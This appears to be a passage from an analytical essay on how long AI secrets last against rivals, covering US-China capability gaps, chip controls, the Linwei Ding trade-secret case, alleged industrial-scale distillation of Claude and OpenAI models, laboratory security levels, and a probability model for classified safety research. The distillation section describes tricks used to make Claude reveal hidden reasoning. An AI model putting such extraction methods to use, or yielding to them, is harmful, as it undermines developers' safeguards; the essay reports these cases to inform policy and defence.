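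Some widely reported gaps are differences in score, which do not show how far behind a model is in time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a record low gap of 3 per cent, which Bloomberg Intelligence found in October 2026 on LiveBench, another combined test, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. If the leaders had needed a year to gain those last 2.3 points, the 3 per cent gap would amount to a lag of a year.

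A different index gave nearly the opposite impression in late November. The best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change came from newer American models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in ways that hurt the Chinese models. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

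### Chips and falling costs

A laboratory can know how to build a model and still lack the computers to train it. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the binding constraint on Chinese computing power is the supply of advanced chips and memory, which abundant electricity cannot replace. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China. In the autumn of 2026 it also tightened the rules on renting them to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai reportedly postponed its releases as a result. If the Chinese lag grows, tighter chip supply and new defences against distillation could both explain it, even if American laboratories kept no more secrets than before.

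Falling costs help the follower. As training methods improve, a laboratory needs less computing to reach any given level of ability. Epoch's estimates of the computing used in training, included in its ECI data, give two examples:

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Computing used by the later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 21 months | About one sixth as much |
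| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 to 9 months | About one seventh as much |

DeepSeek-V3 scored about 7 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, and CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and a final training run is only part of what a laboratory spends on computing. DeepSeek may also have needed less computing because it trained on other models' outputs.

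If the computing needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, a rival with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing has to wait

*h* × log₂(1/*f*) months

before it can afford the same result. The GPT-4 example implies a halving time of about eight months, and the GPT-5 example one of about three. At those rates, a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing would wait 16 months or six. The two answers are too far apart to predict a particular lag, but they show that a shortage of chips could account for all of the usual four to eight months.

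That part of the lag resembles the Soviet Union's wait for uranium and plutonium. Publishing the leader's methods would not give a rival more chips, but it could still shorten the wait. Better methods are one of the main reasons training gets cheaper, and they could let a rival do more with the chips it already owned.

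## 2023 to 2026: theft, copying from outputs and staff moves in AI

A laboratory a few months behind the leader can learn some of what the leader knows without rediscovering it. The leader's employees may copy files or change jobs, and anyone who buys access to its model can record the answers. Sometimes someone releases material by mistake. The evidence for these leaks ranges from a jury's verdict to anonymous claims in the press.

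### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. The charges concerned the hardware and software for training models, not model weights.

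Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China promoting the company.

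In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing against the partial acquittal.

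In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. The department said one of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

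The case shows how easily an insider can remove files, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a secret lasts before it is compromised. Nobody has shown publicly that a leading Chinese laboratory received the files, or that Zhisuan used them to build anything comparable to Google's system. Ding's lawyers argued that there was no proof of commercial use.

### Copying from outputs

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another's outputs, does not require an insider. DeepSeek measured how well this can work, using its own models as teachers. It trained a smaller Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with R1, and the model then scored 72.6 per cent on a school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by reinforcement learning, it scored 47 per cent. Learning from a stronger model's reasoning therefore worked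 much better than reinforcement learning on the small model itself. This is one reason American laboratories hide most of their models' reasoning from users.

The accusations against Chinese companies go back at least to January 2025. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* traces them to public remarks by David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, soon after DeepSeek released R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect their outputs.

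Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which are its own allegations. They are counts of exchanges, each made up of a request and the model's answer.

| Company accused | When Anthropic made the claim | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
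| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | Over 151 million |

The first three figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The last is from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their figures could count some exchanges twice. Even the smaller Alibaba figure is 36 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, though many exchanges may have been useless for training.

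Much of the effort went into recovering hidden reasoning. In one case, Anthropic says, a laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Another laboratory asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American government's cybersecurity agency) published an advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named the four companies in the table plus StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot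 of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). OpenAI linked the activity to more than 15,000 users, and a core group of those users to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation.

The evidence is weaker for later press claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their newest models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the claims rest largely on anonymous sources, and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support them.

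Some people in China have defended distillation more than they have disputed the facts. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July, Chinese officials made a similar defence to American officials, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft.

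Large-scale copying very probably took place. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the American government made similar accusations. But the companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, no court has tested the evidence, and the American agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. Attribution is also hard because the Chinese laboratories share a grey market with many other customers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes resellers who serve students, programmers and hobbyists at 70 to 90 per cent below official prices. They can charge so little partly because they sell records of customers' conversations to model makers, so a laboratory can distil a model without sending it any requests.

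How much distillation helped is less certain than whether it happened. The advisory says that distillation significantly shortened development, while the article in The Straits Times, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Both can be true, since a laboratory might save months of work on its model's programming skills and still not match the leading model's range of abilities.

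Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model is on sale. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Before release, outsiders have no outputs to copy. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has not opened to the general public. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue, much as American commanders gave up some use of the proximity fuze when they restricted it to use over the sea to keep it from the enemy.

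### Staff moves and accidental release

Hiring a rival's staff is normally legal. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former employees must still keep trade secrets, but they remember which experiments failed.

The dispute between xAI and OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate an employee's experience from stolen information. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong, but allowed xAI to amend it.

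Researchers also move between countries. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, went to ByteDance to lead AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Neither has been publicly accused of taking files. Such people can bring tacit knowledge, including the ability to tell early which ideas deserve expensive experiments. The Soviet Union got little of this from its spies, because Fuchs could describe a bomb but was not in Khariton's laboratory to criticise designs.

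Model weights have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Programmers were soon running the smaller models on laptops. The leak resulted more from a loose release policy than from theft. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a file in a routine update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that exposed the tool's source code but not the weights of any model.

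| What a rival gets | What it contains | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model | Chips to run it, and the methods for training the next one |
| Outputs | The behaviour of a released model and some of its abilities | The training method, and any ability the answers do not show |
| People | Tacit knowledge and judgement | Their old colleagues, files and computers |
| Documents | Methods and designs | Chips, and the skill to apply what the documents describe |

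The gap between compromise and reproduction is shortest for model weights. A rival with LLaMA's files and enough chips had a working model the same day.

### How well laboratories are defended

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level should stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
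| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The largest step is the last, from level 4 to level 5. RAND's example of a level 4 attack involves about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million, while its level 5 example involves 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND judged that no laboratory could yet reach level 5 security and that laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

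Companies have since tied their plans to this scale or similar ones. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for less dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its most capable model, including a rule that more than one person must approve access to weights. Anthropic designed these measures to protect against criminals and most other non-state attackers, and said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it repeated RAND's view that level 5 was not yet possible.

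These are mostly the companies' own descriptions of their security. If they are accurate, a determined state could probably still steal a frontier model's weights, and the hardest thief to stop would be an insider working for a state, as Fuchs was.

RAND's levels also do not measure protection against distillation. A company could secure its weights perfectly and still sell its model's answers to a reseller. The agencies' advisory recommends stronger identity checks, varying the answers, and sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. By October 2026 Anthropic was claiming its new defences had cut distillers' data collection by 90 to 99 per cent, though it called the evidence early. Unnamed sources said that Chinese laboratories had then turned to OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's defences mainly changed which company's models the laboratories copied.

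### AI insiders and atomic spies

Most of the known atomic spies acted from political conviction. Ding seems to have wanted to start a company, a more ordinary motive and perhaps a more common one in an industry where people already change jobs for money. Other motives could also matter. Many countries can appeal to national loyalty, whereas the Soviet Union drew on an unusual international following. Some programmers believe on principle that software should be open, and a government can put pressure on an employee's relatives at home.

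The penalties are now much lighter. Fuchs got 14 years in prison, Greenglass 15 and Gold 30, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Ding faced up to ten years on each trade-secret count, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and the judge thought even six months too lenient. The risk of a year in prison might not deter someone from stealing secrets for a start-up, even if the risk of execution would.

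Vetting is also weaker than it was in wartime, although wartime vetting did not stop Fuchs. Private companies have no equivalent of a government security clearance, which includes an investigation of foreign ties. They could screen staff more strictly, but excluding people by nationality would be unjust and could drive away some of their best researchers. The United States made that mistake with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. It deported him in 1955 after unproven accusations of disloyalty, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

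The number of people with access may be the easiest thing for a laboratory to change. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the files he took had been open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him, but if the lawyers were right, Google had given a large group access to designs it considered valuable. Los Alamos had four known spies among about 3,000 technical staff. At the same rate, a laboratory that let 1,500 people see its methods would have two spies. That rate reflects the politics of the 1940s, so it illustrates the risk but can't predict how many spies a laboratory would have today.

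Stealing secrets is also easier now. Soviet agents used couriers and secret meetings to take about 10,000 pages out of the Manhattan Project over several years. Ding needed only a laptop and a cloud account, but his uploads left records that investigators could use. Prosecutors charged him less than two years after the first upload, whereas Fuchs spied for about eight years before he confessed.

### Ideas or scale

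If progress in AI depends on a few difficult ideas, theft should matter a great deal, because an idea can fit in one document. A thief gains much less if progress depends mainly on scale, meaning more chips and data applied to known methods. Similarly, the principle of implosion was more useful to steal than a description of Oak Ridge, which was of limited use to a country that could not yet build the plant.

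Recent cases partly support the argument. Ding's files were about scale, and there is no public sign that they led to a competitive model. But thieves have not gained much from stolen ideas either. Rivals built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's general announcement, though a spy inside the company in 2023 might have given them an earlier start. Stealing ideas is therefore most valuable before release, when competitors do not know which approach works.

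The argument does not hold for weights. A trained model already contains the results of its training, so the more progress depends on scale, the more computing a thief saves by copying the finished file. The equivalent in the Manhattan Project would have been stealing the plutonium, which Soviet spies could not do. Distillation gives a rival part of the same advantage, because each answer reveals a little of what the leader's model learned in training. If scale matters most, protecting weights and limiting distillation should come before protecting research papers. A stolen model still becomes outdated, and the thief needs its own chips to train a successor.

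## How long classified AI safety research would stay ahead of a rival

No public record shows that any government had classified AI safety research as a field by December 2026. This is weak evidence that none had, because a government could do so secretly. The United States has classified some of its tests of frontier models, and several writers have proposed restricting much more.

### What the United States has classified

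President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first outside partners get the model. Developers' participation is voluntary.

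The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework is unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the records and sued for them, and in September it received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the pages reveal the framework only "very partly".

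The *Singapore Consensus* counts risk assessment as AI safety research, and some risk assessment is now secret in the United States, so part of the field is too. That part suits classification best, because a rival cannot discover the questions in a secret test through its own research. But the methods for writing and scoring such tests are ordinary research that others can repeat.

Secret tests are harder to correct. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres check the standards, since they already do secret work and do not depend on developers' money. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist agrees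 that secret approval inspires little confidence and notes that nobody approves medicines that way. But he thinks the government has little to hide yet, because private companies know more about AI safety. He also thinks an early look at new cyber abilities could be worth keeping private.

Two newer American bodies may produce more secrets. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House's new AI task force has told laboratories to report incidents. Those reports could together reveal flaws in the newest models, which would give officials some reason to classify them. In November the Justice Department created a unit to stop foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

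### A law for classifying AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the United States could classify AI research, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. That act restricts nuclear information even when private researchers produce it. Agencies would decide which kinds of AI research to classify, and anyone who published that research would face penalties similar to those for other classified information. The paper mainly concerns research that makes models more capable and does not single out safety research.

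Congress would have to pass a new law, and the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A judge issued such a ban against *The Progressive* in 1979, but the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

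University research has the strongest free-speech protection, and company research may have somewhat less. In 1996 a federal court in California accepted an academic's argument that his encryption software was speech, but the question never reached the Supreme Court. A paper on making models behave better would rarely pose an immediate threat, though a working method for defeating a model's safeguards might. The government can more easily classify research it carries out or pays for, so without a new law, secrecy would cover only part of the field. Even with a new law, researchers abroad could publish the same results.

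### Buying time for safety

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in detail for much stricter security at AI laboratories. He wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets. He thought the secrets were more urgent because laboratories were already developing the methods that he expected to lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thought those methods could be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. He called for strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, data centres cut off from outside networks, and secure rooms for all research staff, presumably including safety researchers.

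Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly to allow time for safety work. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave "at least a reasonable margin to get safety right", while one or two months would leave none. The longer lead might allow, for example, six more months of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) while AI was improving fastest.

He argued that laboratories could keep these secrets because, although thousands of people had access to important secrets in 2024, only dozens need the details of any one method. He compared them with trading firms, which stay ahead even though an employee could give away the firm's methods in an hour's conversation. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because many trading firms can make departing staff wait months before joining a competitor, which Californian laboratories generally cannot do.

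Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they protected their methods, and predicted that they would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Two years later, most measured lags were four to eight months. This fits his warning, but leaks may not be the cause, because nobody has shown that OpenAI's rivals needed stolen details to build their own reasoning models. He also claims that Fermi's silence about graphite ultimately doomed the German bomb effort, but the evidence is too weak to be that certain.

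Some people who propose milder measures than Aschenbrenner also want a longer lead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. They also want it to prepare for agreements with other countries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the protection of algorithmic secrets among their open questions about what a national AI project would need. However, they think such a project would be unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt.

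Ord draws a different lesson from the atomic bomb, that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of AI research. He argues against developing powerful AI first and working on safety just before it becomes dangerous. If secrets leak in two months to two years, as he estimates, rivals would be close behind and there would be almost no time left for safety. He accepts that Soviet spies had unusually favourable conditions, but he guesses that spying will remain highly effective.

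Several other wartime secrets lasted longer than Ord's range, so his estimate may be too pessimistic. But his conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. Nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve, and a project that starts early can still use whatever lead it has.

### Whether rivals should have safety methods

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe worry more about how secrecy affects the people who keep it. According to Hatz, they argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations and destroy the trust that cooperation requires. They studied the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. In their account, excessive secrecy, domestic politics, fears for national sovereignty and growing Cold War hostility all helped erode support for the plan. That hostility alone might have defeated the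 plan, so the case offers only limited support for their view of secrecy.

Others want rivals to have safety methods because an accident anywhere could harm everyone. People who favour a race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, assume that it could overpower any army. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. By the same reasoning, a rival that loses control of its own system also endangers its neighbours, which gives them a reason to help it avoid mistakes.

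*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. Each country's AI could separately cause a catastrophe, and Gan assumes the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both sides for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they verifiably match each other's safety research. The payoffs behind these numbers are illustrative guesses, so the direction of the change is more useful than its size.

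Sharing can be hard even when both sides want it. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that exchanging information was not enough for the more complex technologies. Engineers had to work closely together, which required trust because each side might expose something sensitive. AI safety methods that depend on tacit knowledge could present the same problem.

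Helping a rival with safety also has possible drawbacks. Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Some safety research also improves products. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and later helped turn language models into useful assistants.

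Much of the disagreement is about whether a rival would go ahead with its most dangerous work without a safety method. Withholding the method slows that work if the rival would wait until it had one. Otherwise, withholding it makes an accident more likely and brings no benefit.

### How quickly others find the same result

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published an interpretability method that uses sparse autoencoders to study how language models arrive at their answers. About three weeks later, Anthropic published very similar work. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks the activity inside a larger model into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a programming language.

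The two groups worked separately, but they had read much of the same literature. Anthropic had suggested this kind of approach in 2022, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues had published early results that December. If those papers had been secret, the second group might have taken much longer.

A similar case began in February 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In June two groups, one of them at OpenAI, reported within about two weeks of each other that they had found patterns inside a model that controlled this behaviour and could be used to reduce it. Anthropic described a closely related method at the start of August. These laboratories reached similar explanations four to six months after the February report.

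These cases probably make rediscovery look faster than it usually is, because people notice when two groups publish the same result at about the same time but cannot count the results that only one group has found and kept to itself. All of this research was also done in the open. Classification would deprive a rival of hints from new publications, but the rival could still use the large existing literature. An average lead of a year therefore seems a reasonable starting guess for a classified result, though the true figure could be much lower or higher.

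A rival can learn a classified result if a university in a third country finds it independently and publishes it. Suppose six groups work separately on a problem, and each would take six years on average to solve it. If each group's chance of success stays constant over time, the first solution arrives after one year on average. A safety problem that many people are studying is therefore a poor candidate for classification, even if the rival has few safety researchers.

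AI could make rediscovery even faster. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research. Strong models may let a rival try many more ideas than its human staff could, and only one of those ideas would need to match the secret. A rival a few months behind in AI would soon have similarly strong models.

### A calculation of time bought

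Suppose a rival can get a classified result by rediscovering it or through a leak, including theft and careless talk. Suppose also that the chance of each stays constant over time, and that rediscovery alone would take 12 months on average and a leak alone would take 24. Within a year, the chance of rediscovery would then be about 63 per cent and the chance of a leak about 39 per cent.

To combine the two, add their monthly rates:

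1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8

The secret therefore lasts eight months on average, less than either wait alone. If the rival would have needed two months to absorb a published version, secrecy buys

8 − 2 = 6 months

There is about a 22 per cent chance that the secret ends within the first two months, in which case secrecy gains no time. The simple subtraction counts those cases as losses. Counting them as zero instead raises the average slightly, to 6.2 months. Including the time a rival would need to absorb a leaked document would add a little more than half a month.

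| Change to the example | Rediscovery alone | Leak alone | Time to absorb if published | Average life of secret | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 months | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Rediscovery takes twice as long | 24 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Rediscovery takes half as long | 6 | 24 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Leaks take twice as long | 12 | 48 | 2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Leaks take half as long | 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
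| Nothing ever leaks | 12 | Never | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Rival absorbs papers faster | 12 | 24 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Rival absorbs papers more slowly | 12 | 24 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

How long the research stays secret depends most on how long a rival takes to rediscover it. Doubling that time would keep the secret four months longer, the same gain as stopping every leak. In the original example, rediscovery ends the secret two times out of three, so better security can help only in the remaining third. Security matters more when a leak is likely to come first.

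In this example, even perfect security gives a lead of only ten months, less than the one to two years Aschenbrenner wanted. For secrecy alone to give a one-to-two-year lead, a rival would have to take 14 to 26 months on average to rediscover the result, with no leaks. A country might still have a lead that long for other reasons, such as more computing power.

Automated research would shorten the time to rediscovery, but it might also help a rival absorb published work faster. If rediscovery took four months instead of 12, secrecy would delay the rival by about six weeks compared with publication. If the rival could also absorb a paper in two weeks, the delay would be nearly three months, because publication would then help the rival sooner.

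The six-month estimate assumes, for convenience, that the chances of rediscovery and of a leak stay constant over time. But a difficult result may take some minimum time to find, and the chance of finding it may rise as the public literature grows. If rediscovery always took exactly 12 months and a leak exactly 24, secrecy would gain ten months instead of six. The true figure may lie between the two. Aschenbrenner also accepted that security might slow American research by 10 per cent, which would make an 18-month project take 20 months and cancel two of the months gained.

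Gan's model offers a comparison for AI development as a whole. It divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. In a simple version, if the leader stops,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that closes each month through learning from the leader, and *u* is how much faster the follower learns from the leader than from its own research at the start. Gan takes a follower six months behind that would need 12 months to catch up. This implies a *u* of about 3.9 and a *δ* of about 13 per cent.

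In this model, halving what the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, and stopping all of that learning lengthens it to about 29. Incomplete secrecy therefore adds little delay, because the follower can still learn most of what it needs. The model's inputs are judgements from a scenario, not measurements. Classification also could not stop all of the learning, since some of it comes from products on sale.

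### Four kinds of safety result

The estimates below are rough judgements that assume security somewhat better than a typical laboratory's. The flaws in the last row are in a model the rival can use.

| Result | Rediscovery alone | Leak alone | Time to absorb if published | Time bought | What probably ends the secret first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month | 3 months | Rediscovery |
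| Training recipe | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months | 5 months | Theft or staff moves |
| Interpretability tool | 12 months | 24 months | 2 months | 6 months | Rediscovery |
| List of known flaws | 4 months | 12 months | Almost none | 3 months | The rival's own testing |

Somebody can explain a general idea in a conversation, such as looking for separable features inside a model or having one AI check another's work. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. But rediscovery is still the main danger, because many groups share the background that leads to such ideas. Making leaks three times as rare would extend the lead only from three months to about four. An idea that nobody else is close to could give a much longer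 lead, as the idea for the hydrogen bomb did.

A training recipe contains the data, settings and order of steps that make a model behave well. Finding one takes many expensive experiments, and a rival may never arrive at exactly the same one. But a former employee can remember much of it, and an insider can copy the rest. The one-year average for leaks follows the Seitz task force's advice not to rely on vital secrets for more than a year. If tighter security raised the average to three years, secrecy would delay a rival by about 11 months instead of five. Aschenbrenner's measures would help more here than with the other three kinds, but once the model was on sale, a rival could still copy some of the resulting behaviour by distillation.

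A rival may be able to run a stolen interpretability tool almost immediately, though it would usually need computing power to adapt the tool to its own model. The 24-month average for leaks is close to the median for the wartime secrets. A tool that hundreds of engineers use every day would probably leak sooner than one that only a small team uses.

A list of known flaws might include prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or dangerous abilities that the usual tests miss. Anyone who can use the model can look for the same flaws, so the secret may not last long after release. Before release, outsiders have nothing to test, and the main danger is a leak. The list needs to stay secret only until the developer fixes the flaws, so three months may still be enough. A list that stays secret for three months on average has about an 85 per cent chance of lasting through a two-week repair, but only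 about a 14 per cent chance of lasting through a six-month one. The Seitz task force made an exception for weapons' vulnerabilities for much the same reason. In AI, however, an attack on one model often works on others, so a rival that never sees the list may leave the same flaw in its own model.

### When the rival's models are still behind

Some safety methods matter only for models that a rival has not yet built. Suppose the rival is six months behind in AI and has no use for a method until its own models catch up. Keeping the method secret for less than six months would not set the rival back. Similarly, the recipient of the stolen recipe had no use for it while still building furnaces.

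With the same eight-month average, there is a 47 per cent chance that the secret still holds after six months. If it does, the rival will wait another eight months on average, because under constant chances a secret that has survived is no more likely to end soon than a new one. The average delay is therefore

0.47 × 8 ≈ 3.8 months

instead of about six. All of this delay comes after the rival has built the kind of model that the method was meant to make safe. If the rival puts the model to use anyway, it does so without the method for those eight months on average.
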